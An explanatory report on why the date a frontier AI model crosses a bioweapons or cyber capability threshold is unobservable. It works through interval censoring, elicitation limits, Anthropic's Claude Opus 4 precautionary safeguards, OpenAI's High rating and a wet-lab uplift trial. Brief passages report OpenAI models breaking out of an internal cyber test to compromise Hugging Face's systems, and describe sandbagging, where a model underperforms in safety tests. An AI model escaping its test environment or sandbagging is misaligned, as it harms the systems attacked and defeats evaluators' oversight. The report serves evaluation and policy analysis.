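# Why the true crossing date of an AI capability threshold is unobservable

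## Thresholds, crossing dates and why tests only bracket them

A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which an AI developer says its models need stronger safeguards. Thresholds usually cover help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The research organization METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI developer Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. California law now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess these thresholds.

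Crossing a threshold has different consequences at different companies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High level must have security controls during development and effective safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them. (OpenAI was rewriting these rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so "High" and "Critical" here have their April 2025 meanings.) Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release. Anthropic's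 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each threshold, what the company plans to do and, separately, what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

All of this assumes some advance warning, because safeguards take time to build. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to get that warning from early-warning evaluations, which are tests set to trigger below the threshold, and to run them often enough that the warning would come before the crossing. The lead time is the crossing date minus the warning date, so it is negative if the warning came late. The warning date is easy to look up, but nobody observes the crossing.

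### Two ways to word a threshold

A crossing can be dated only if the threshold is definite, and developers define thresholds in two different ways. Some thresholds concern uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available means, such as the internet, while others concern what the model itself can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading companies' cyber thresholds and sorts them this way. The table follows that comparison and adds OpenAI's biological threshold.

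| Threshold | What a model must do to meet it | Wording | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Uplift and expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, cyber High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Capability | None given |
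| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Capability | None given |
| OpenAI, biological High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Uplift | Tools available in 2021 |

The last row shows that one company's framework can use both kinds of wording. Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, when it dropped a category it had never finished defining, so its models have no cyber crossing date.

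The difference in wording can change the date. As Anterola and colleagues point out, one and the same model can satisfy OpenAI's High without yet triggering Google's level. Their own formula helps to explain why. They write the expected harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a successful attempt does. A model can push up any of the three. But all three also depend on things outside the model, such as how many criminals are trying and how promptly companies patch their software. Access matters too, and the authors multiply the total by a factor for it, set at 1 for a public interface, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download. Read strictly, then, an expected-harm threshold could be crossed on a day when no model changed. Google DeepMind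 softens this by describing each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs in order to cause the harm, which ties the date back to the model, though somebody still has to judge which capabilities those are.

Uplift also takes longer to measure than capability. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a practice network by having it try. To measure uplift, researchers need people with the model, people without it, and a task long enough for the difference to show. Capability thresholds can be vague too, with terms like "reasonably hardened" and "many", but testing them requires measuring only the model.

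### Five dates, one of them the crossing

Writers on AI risk often speak of the moment when a model "became dangerous". At least five events compete for that description:

1. The first checkpoint with the ability comes into existence. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, during or after training, that someone can test.
2. A test first shows the ability.
3. The developer decides that the model has crossed the threshold, or that it can no longer say otherwise.
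4. The developer releases the model.
5. Somebody uses the ability in the real world, or the model does so unprompted.

The crossing date is the first of these, the date on which a model that meets the threshold first exists, whether or not anyone knows it. This report defines it that way because a thief or a rogue employee can take a model as soon as it exists, and OpenAI's Critical level calls for safeguards from that point, long before any release. The other four events leave records, so they are tempting substitutes for the crossing date.

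These events may be a few days or many months apart. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported tests of an upcoming model from "the past few days" and a conclusion the company had reached "last night". That fixes the second and third dates to within a week, before the release, but leaves the first open. The events also don't always happen in the order listed. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. At least one of those models was unreleased, so its first effect on the outside world came before it had any customers.

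### What two test results can establish

Medicine has long faced this problem. Suppose a patient tests negative for an infection on March 1 and positive on the same test on September 1. The patient caught the infection during those six months, but the two results give no reason to prefer April over August. Statisticians call the infection date interval-censored because they know only that it falls between two observation dates. If the patient had tested negative in March and never returned, the date of any infection would be right-censored, with no upper limit. If a patient tests positive on a first visit, the infection date is left-censored, with no lower limit, since the infection might be a week old or ten years old.

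More visits would narrow the six months, but more precise laboratory equipment would not. The reliability of the lower limit also depends on how well the test detects an infection that is present. Many tests miss an infection in its first weeks, so the March result excludes an infection in January with some confidence but is almost no evidence against one in late February.

For a model the notation is short. Let T be the crossing date, L the date of the last checkpoint that a developer correctly found to be below the threshold, and R the date of the first checkpoint that demonstrably meets it. Then

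L < T ≤ R

and the pair of results gives no more than that. If the developer has only negative findings, R is missing and the crossing is right-censored. If the first valid test is already positive, L is missing and the crossing is left-censored.

R should be the date the checkpoint was created, which may be weeks before anyone tested it. A reader who knows only the test date has a looser upper limit than the developer does. L is a true lower limit for the company's crossing date only if the model that was ruled out (found by the developer to be below the threshold) was the most capable one the company had in the relevant respect. Unlike a clinic examining one patient, a developer has a whole family of models in progress. A rule-out covers only the model tested, and the company may already have a stronger checkpoint on the day of the test.

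### Why the observations are so far apart

Most public test results come out with model releases, and ability can change a lot between releases. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives scores on a hacking exercise of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Thresholds of 40% and 70% would have the same bracket, August to November. Anterola and colleagues report a similar jump on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and finished none of its ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview, in April, averaged 22 steps and finished six of ten. If the threshold is a first complete run, which they propose as a common minimum for the industry, Anthropic's models crossed it between February and April, provided the ten failures in February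 accurately reflected the earlier model's ability.

Developers can check a model's capabilities between releases. OpenAI may pick a checkpoint to evaluate during training if it forecasts severe risk before release. Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a raw model for use. These lighter checks draw on general benchmarks and details such as the model's size. Google DeepMind does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if it judges the differences significant. A developer's private bracket may therefore be narrower than any the public can reconstruct.

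Written policies schedule assessments and reports months apart. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model, though a release significantly more capable than anything it has analyzed publicly requires a separate analysis. According to METR, Microsoft repeats its first-stage assessment at least every six months, while the Korean company Naver aims for every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months. These gaps are long relative to the changes in the hacking scores, since three months separated GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

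More frequent tests narrow the interval between L and R, but with a fixed staff they may be rushed, and rushed tests make L less trustworthy. Anthropic encountered a minor case of this trade-off when it tried a three-month testing interval under its first policy. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, which is on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted to finishing one round of tests three days late and said that the delay had made the tests better. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

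Outside testers have even less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access periods that companies and testers have disclosed in published documents. An AI model compiled the list and a human spot-checked it, it stops at April 2026, and many companies never disclose the figure. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days and its American counterpart had one week. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had eight days with GPT-5.5 that April. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The longest recent case on the list is GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release and evaluated for three weeks. The European code regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus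 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

Short testing windows affect the quality of tests but have little effect on how often testing happens, because nearly all of these windows fall in the last few weeks before a release. If a dozen outside testers work in the same week, their results count as one observation for bracketing the crossing date.

### When a negative result means a weak test

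Simply asking a model to do a task does not always reveal whether it can. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out an ability. Safety training can make a model refuse tasks it could do, so testers often use a version that rarely refuses. They may also let the model run code or search the web, or train it further on similar tasks. METR warns that without dedicated elicitation, tests can significantly underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI says it regards any one-time elicitation in its own work as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use.

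Testers sometimes leave out even well-known techniques. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, in which testers take the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It may well have been right, but it made that judgment without rerunning the evaluations with the missing techniques.

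Test results also depend on the computing budget. On the 32-step network, success rises by as much as 59% when testers let a model generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) instead of 10 million, with no sign of leveling off. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn that a model that completes none of ten runs at 100 million tokens might complete one with a larger budget.

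Chance also affects the results. GPT-5.5 completed two of its ten runs, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would fail all ten about one time in nine (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Ten straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 26%. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 below 5%, a tighter bound than ten runs can support without other evidence. For a threshold defined by a first success, February's lower limit is therefore somewhat doubtful.

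A model may also perform below its ability in a test. OpenAI's framework has a research category for "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than under real conditions. Some abilities surface only after release, once users have built better tools around the model. Such a discovery moves the crossing date earlier, because the date is defined by when the ability was present in the checkpoint, and it shows that the original rule-out was mistaken.

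Positive results also need care, because most quick tests are proxies for the real-world ability that the threshold names. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the capability threshold. An internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence. The gap between proxy and threshold is widest in biology. According to Anterola and colleagues, existing tests concentrate on planning and laboratory know-how, and there is no agreed AI test for the last stages of making and using a weapon. A model may therefore pass every proxy without meeting the threshold, in which case R is too early or does not exist yet. Anthropic says that it cannot at present specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been passed. Under that policy, the company works out which result counts as the first positive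 after the results are in.

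## Claude Opus 4 and the bioweapons threshold: safeguards without a verdict

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, and announced that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic measures that help against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, so this is an uplift threshold with a fixed baseline. Its testers concentrate on biology, because a pandemic could do the most damage.

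Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2, the baseline, included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added security meant to stop sophisticated criminals from stealing the model, and classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations and block weapons-related help in real time. Anthropic said in its announcement that a model needed the higher level if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. The rule could therefore require ASL-3 safeguards without anyone showing that a model had crossed the threshold.

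### The rule-out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The last top model that Anthropic cleared was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (the safety report it published with the model) describes the most direct evidence, a trial in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside contractors averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%, so the model multiplied average scores by about 2.1. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had considered the risk acceptable up to a factor of 2.8 and expected significant additional risk from a factor of 5 upward. No participant in either group wrote a convincing plan without critical errors.

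Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but the rest of the evidence was less reassuring. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology task, where a score below 50% would rule it out and one above 80% would rule it in. It also beat human experts on a set of virology questions. A public benchmark of laboratory skills had become so easy that Anthropic stopped counting it as a valid way to rule a model out. In the planning trial, one employee with access to the model scored 91%. Anthropic ran that trial on an earlier checkpoint, not the released one, and checked only that the two performed similarly on automated tests.

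Anthropic acknowledged a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. After the launch, it decided to apply them to its next top model, which became Claude Opus 4, even if it had not established by then that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready early and to get practice in running them.

### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, designed to show that a model is below the threshold if it scores low, from rule-in tests, designed to show that it is above the threshold if it scores high. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 says the company prioritized rule-out tests. The table compares the results for the two models.

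| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score with the model divided by score without | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more significant risk | 2.1, later regraded as 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 69.7% on a single task | 83% and 72% on two tasks |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
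| Questions on biological weapons, answered better than experts | More than 80%, or 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

These results don't settle whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. On one virology task it passed the mark for ruling a model in, using the best of five attempts, and on the other it stayed in the undecided zone. Its score on the weapons questions was unchanged from the previous model's, though Anthropic considers the human grading of that test unreliable and gives the older model's score as 18 in one report and 17 in another. No model completed the whole task in a test of getting around DNA-synthesis companies' screening. Deloitte's experts spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the model. They saw substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

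The planning trial came closest to measuring the capability that the threshold describes. Groups of 8 to 10 people averaged 25% without a model and 63% with Opus 4. The ratio of 2.53 is under the limit of 2.8, so Anthropic could have called this a pass, but it judged the result too close to the limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

The arithmetic supports that caution. Anthropic reports the average without a model as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If the true figure were 22%, with everything else unchanged, the ratio would be 2.86, above the 2.8 limit. The grading scheme was another source of error. When Deloitte revised it, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell 27%, from about 2.1 to 1.53, but the limits of 2.8 and 5 stayed the same. Opus 4 was only 10% below the 2.8 limit. If the revision lowered both models' ratios in the same proportion, which nobody has shown, Opus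 4 would have scored about 3.5 under the old scheme.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, point out that the upper limit, five times an average of 25%, is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached a ratio of 5 in this trial, however dangerous it was. Anthropic listed an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 points between the groups, it was also unreachable. If it means an average score of 80%, the mark Anthropic had registered in advance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trial could have produced a positive result, and Opus 4 scored 17 points below that mark.

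Even a clear positive result would have applied only to written plans. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real task because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It had separately funded longer studies of laboratory skills.

### The difference between "cannot rule out" and "has crossed"

A good rule-out test should rarely miss a dangerous model, which means it also flags many harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test flags 95% of models above the threshold and 40% of those below. If a model had a 30% chance of being above the threshold before the test, a flag raises that to about 50%. That is ample reason to turn on safeguards, but it doesn't justify announcing that the model has crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg argue similarly about biology benchmarks in general, saying that a poor score is good evidence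 that a model adds little risk, but a good score is highly ambiguous.

In the notation of the previous section, the record after May 2025 gives a lower limit, L, but no upper limit, R, so the crossing date T is right-censored. L is the date of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it holds only if Anthropic was right to rule that model out. The main reassurance at the time was that every plan still contained critical errors, but so did the plans people wrote with Opus 4, which Anthropic declined to clear. The two decisions therefore differ mostly in how close to the threshold the company was willing to clear a model. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in fact already met the threshold, T would be earlier than L, and the lower limit would have to move back to the date of an older model that really was below the threshold.

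Anthropic did clear a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025 and kept it at ASL-2. Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial and scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks. Clearing Sonnet 4 cannot move L forward, because by then Anthropic had a stronger model, Opus 4, whose status was unresolved.

If Opus 4 met the threshold, the crossing happened between early 2025 and May 2025; otherwise it came later, with some successor. Anthropic's tests do not establish which is true, so May 2025 is the date of a decision and a release, but not necessarily of the crossing.

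Even in the first case, May would only be the latest possible date. Anthropic tested several checkpoints during training and found that some were better at biology and others at hacking or autonomous work. For the internal decision, it collected the highest score any checkpoint reached, while the public results come mostly from the released model. The first checkpoint to meet the threshold, if there was one, could have been weeks older than the released model, and could even have been better at biology.

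Ho and Berg offer some outside support for Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3. They compared the biological testing of eight AI companies and found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Skeptics doubt that they do, because the work needs physical skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which existing tests barely cover. But the tests couldn't rule out the danger, so Ho and Berg thought the decision was "largely justified". Readers can check the planning trial's ratio of 2.53 but not the scores used to calculate it. Ho and Berg complain that outsiders must take much of the evidence on trust because the trial's grading scheme is not public.

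### OpenAI's precautionary rating

Two months later OpenAI reached a similar position but gave it a more misleading label. On July 17, 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for its user, and rated it High in biology, a first for an OpenAI model. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI has "decided to treat this launch as High capability" but lacks "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, which is how the company defines High. A table of ratings by date would show "High" for July 2025, which readers could mistake for a crossing date even though OpenAI had expressly declined to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

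OpenAI's reasoning also makes the lower limit on the crossing date less certain. The company described its previous models as already "on the cusp" of High and the new one as an incremental improvement, and argued that recent steps that might each look minor could together carry a model over the threshold. That is a sensible reason to act, but it also means OpenAI could not identify the step at which the crossing happened or would happen. If a model is already on the cusp, there is only weak support for saying it has not crossed. Anthropic could at least point to a visible jump between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and some of its outside testers thought Opus 4 "qualitatively" different from anything they had tested before.

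The test results for ChatGPT agent were as mixed as Anthropic's. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than older models, which had all already passed the human average. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but below the median expert score of 42%. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, and it answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Seven outside experts saw substantial potential for it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

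One of SecureBio's results shows how unreliable such observations can be. During its tests on two other question sets, the product's behavior apparently changed, and the agent began answering after reasoning only once, typically for about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's, which, taken at face value, would mean that the newer model knew less biology.

An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) said the company "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought that releasing it without these safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-5, its next major model and a more capable one, and used almost the same sentence about missing evidence, again without establishing whether the model had crossed the threshold.

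### The "zone of ambiguity" and later verdicts

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return the model to ASL-2 if it proved to be below the threshold. The company's testing soon shifted toward the next threshold, ASL-4. When it released Opus 4.1 that August, it headed the main group of biology tests "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" and kept some automated ASL-3 tests as an addition. Anthropic also aimed the human trial and expert testing in a later system card at ASL-4. It had little practical reason to go back to Opus 4, since the safeguards for the lower threshold were already running and there was always a newer model to test.

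When Anthropic announced a new version of its policy on February 24, 2026, it said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not say whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example. Its models now passed most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. A large wet-lab trial that the company had supported also left the question open.

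In some range of capability, quick tests can no longer show that a model is safe, but slower and more realistic evidence would not yet show that it is dangerous. The threshold is somewhere in this range, and a model can stay there for its whole commercial life. Running the same quick tests more often would date a model's entry into the range more precisely, but it would not help date when the model crosses the threshold.

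Anthropic's later wording changed by small steps:

| Date | Model | Anthropic's position | Effect on the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "Sufficiently far away" from the threshold | Lower limit |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Cannot rule out that it has crossed | None |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "We treat the model as having" the capability | None |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "We judge that the model has" the capability | Upper limit |

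Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, falls between the second and third rows. It describes Claude Opus 4.6 as having "high levels" of knowledge in biology and chemistry, but its summary does not say whether the model crossed the threshold. By then Anthropic was replacing the CBRN threshold with CB-1, which covers only chemical and biological weapons. The system card for Mythos 5 still states a decision about how to handle the model.

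The last row differs from the others because it records a positive judgment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon. If the judgment is right, Anthropic's crossing date finally has an upper limit and falls between early 2025 and September 1, 2026, a range of about a year and a half that includes Opus 4 and a series of successors.

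The two ends of this bracket may not belong to the same threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, CB-1 kept the older phrase about significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds and added that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the company had rewritten its threshold definitions again in August, in more specific terms. The September summary covers synthesizing a known weapon, while the 2025 wording also covered obtaining and deploying one. These may be differences in wording, but a model could meet a threshold for synthesis without meeting one for deployment, and the upper limit would then apply to a slightly different event.

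A finding about Mythos 5.1 is also not evidence about Opus 4, which was more than a year older. Looking back, Anthropic still described its 2025 decision as a precaution, made because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training. The question of whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold seems to have been dropped without an answer.

### Who gains from a missing verdict

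A company that never reaches a verdict may never have to keep the promises that depend on one. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained a promise to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. Opus 4 arrived with the ASL-4 safeguards still largely undefined. Had the promise come due? Since Anthropic had not determined that the model met the threshold, it was possible to argue either way. (Anthropic's own answer was that a revision in October 2024 had superseded the promise.)

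It also takes more evidence to show that a model has crossed the threshold than to say it has not. A company can rule out a crossing by naming one step at which people still fail, but to show one it would need evidence about nearly the whole path to a weapon, which no responsible company will test from end to end. Ho and Berg add that AI companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings extra costs and delays. Ho and Berg would trust outside testers more.

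The reply is that a careful company should act before the evidence is complete. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, takes this view of ChatGPT agent. Its *Risky Business* lists the High rating "even without definitive evidence of risk" among the practices that other developers should copy. Waiting for proof could mean waiting for a trial that ends months after the model's public release. Anthropic's 2025 rule did not use the lopsided standard for ASL-3, since doubt counted in favor of the safeguards.

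The reply is convincing about the safeguards themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted the precautions that a crossing would require, although neither had found that one had occurred, and Anthropic did so for a model whose result was below the company's own limit of 2.8. If Anthropic had waited for a positive finding, its models might have run without ASL-3 until well into 2026.

Without knowing when Anthropic's models crossed the threshold, nobody can say how serious a gap the company disclosed in its protections was. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not cover traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. The gap was a lapse in a precaution if Opus 4 and its successors were below the threshold,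 but if they were above it, tens of thousands of people had a model able to help them significantly toward a weapon, without the main safeguard against that.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and rival companies to act together, but it now concedes that its internal uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for that. It replaced the old policy with commitments it considers more realistic, and its reasons include the zone of ambiguity, an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels alone. The critics have a point here, because uncertainty about a crossing led to stronger safeguards for one model in 2025 but helped to justify loosening the promises about later models in 2026.

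Anthropic also found that it could run ASL-3 as a precaution at a reasonable cost. It warned, however, that one company might be unable to put in place the stronger protections its earlier policy had envisaged for higher levels. The next biological threshold, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons. As of June 2026, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be below it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

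## The 2025 wet-lab trial: measuring uplift takes longer than a model generation

Quizzes and written plans could not show whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed Anthropic's bioweapons threshold. A more direct approach is to put beginners in a laboratory, give some of them the models, and count how many succeed. Active Site, a research nonprofit, did this in the summer of 2025, with Opus 4 among the models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and call the study the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind. The trial came much closer to the real task than the tests developers run before a release, but it still doesn't show whether that summer's models were above or below an uplift threshold. Small numbers are part of the reason, though a larger trial would have had some of the same difficulties.

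### Beginners in a laboratory

The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models. A computer program then randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The internet group could read websites and watch videos, but Active Site blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all, and participants could not study at home.

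Active Site set five tasks. One was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, and another was measuring genetic material in a sample. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but they had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began.

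### Four successes against five

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
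| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The percentages in the last row reflect only nine successes. Five of the 76 participants without models finished all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with models, so the ratio of success rates was (4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.79. One more success in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 0.99. Two more successes there and one fewer in the other group would have raised it to 1.48. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, also warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

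The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the internet group's success rate was 6.6%, this corresponds to success rates of about 1.6% to 17% with the models. The interval therefore includes a large reduction in success, no effect, and more than a doubling.

Almost everyone had expected more successes. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the same kind of calculation, a trial would need about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

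Outside forecasters were wrong in the same direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off with 30% and 40%, but the ratio of their two medians, 1.33, was close to the researchers' own best estimate from all the data combined. With 17 virologists, that may be luck.

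That combined estimate comes from a statistical model that uses data from all five tasks and allows for differences in individual skill. The estimated ratio is 1.32 for finishing the core tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). This analysis uses far more information than the nine full successes, but the researchers did not plan it in advance. They estimated an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all with a typical task. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, the probability of at least a doubling is about 13%.

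Whether the trial rules out a crossing depends on where the threshold is. If the threshold were a fivefold improvement on tasks like these, the trial would be decent evidence that the models were below it. If it were a doubling, the models were probably below it, but a 13% chance of being wrong is high for a threshold that concerns mass casualties. If it were a 25% improvement, the models were more likely above it than below. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful. Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5 applied to scores on written plans, and there is no reason to assume the same numbers suit laboratory work.

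There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. More of them succeeded, too, although the difference in success rate narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But the researchers tested only for a benefit and did not correct for testing several tasks, so one result of this kind is weak evidence. The group with models was also ahead on 21 of the tasks' 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group that gets more people through the first step of a task will tend to be ahead on the later steps too.

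### The same generation of models at a desk

In the same month, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies their training data, published a study with a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. On three of the four problem sets with an expert baseline, novices with models beat the experts, who had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

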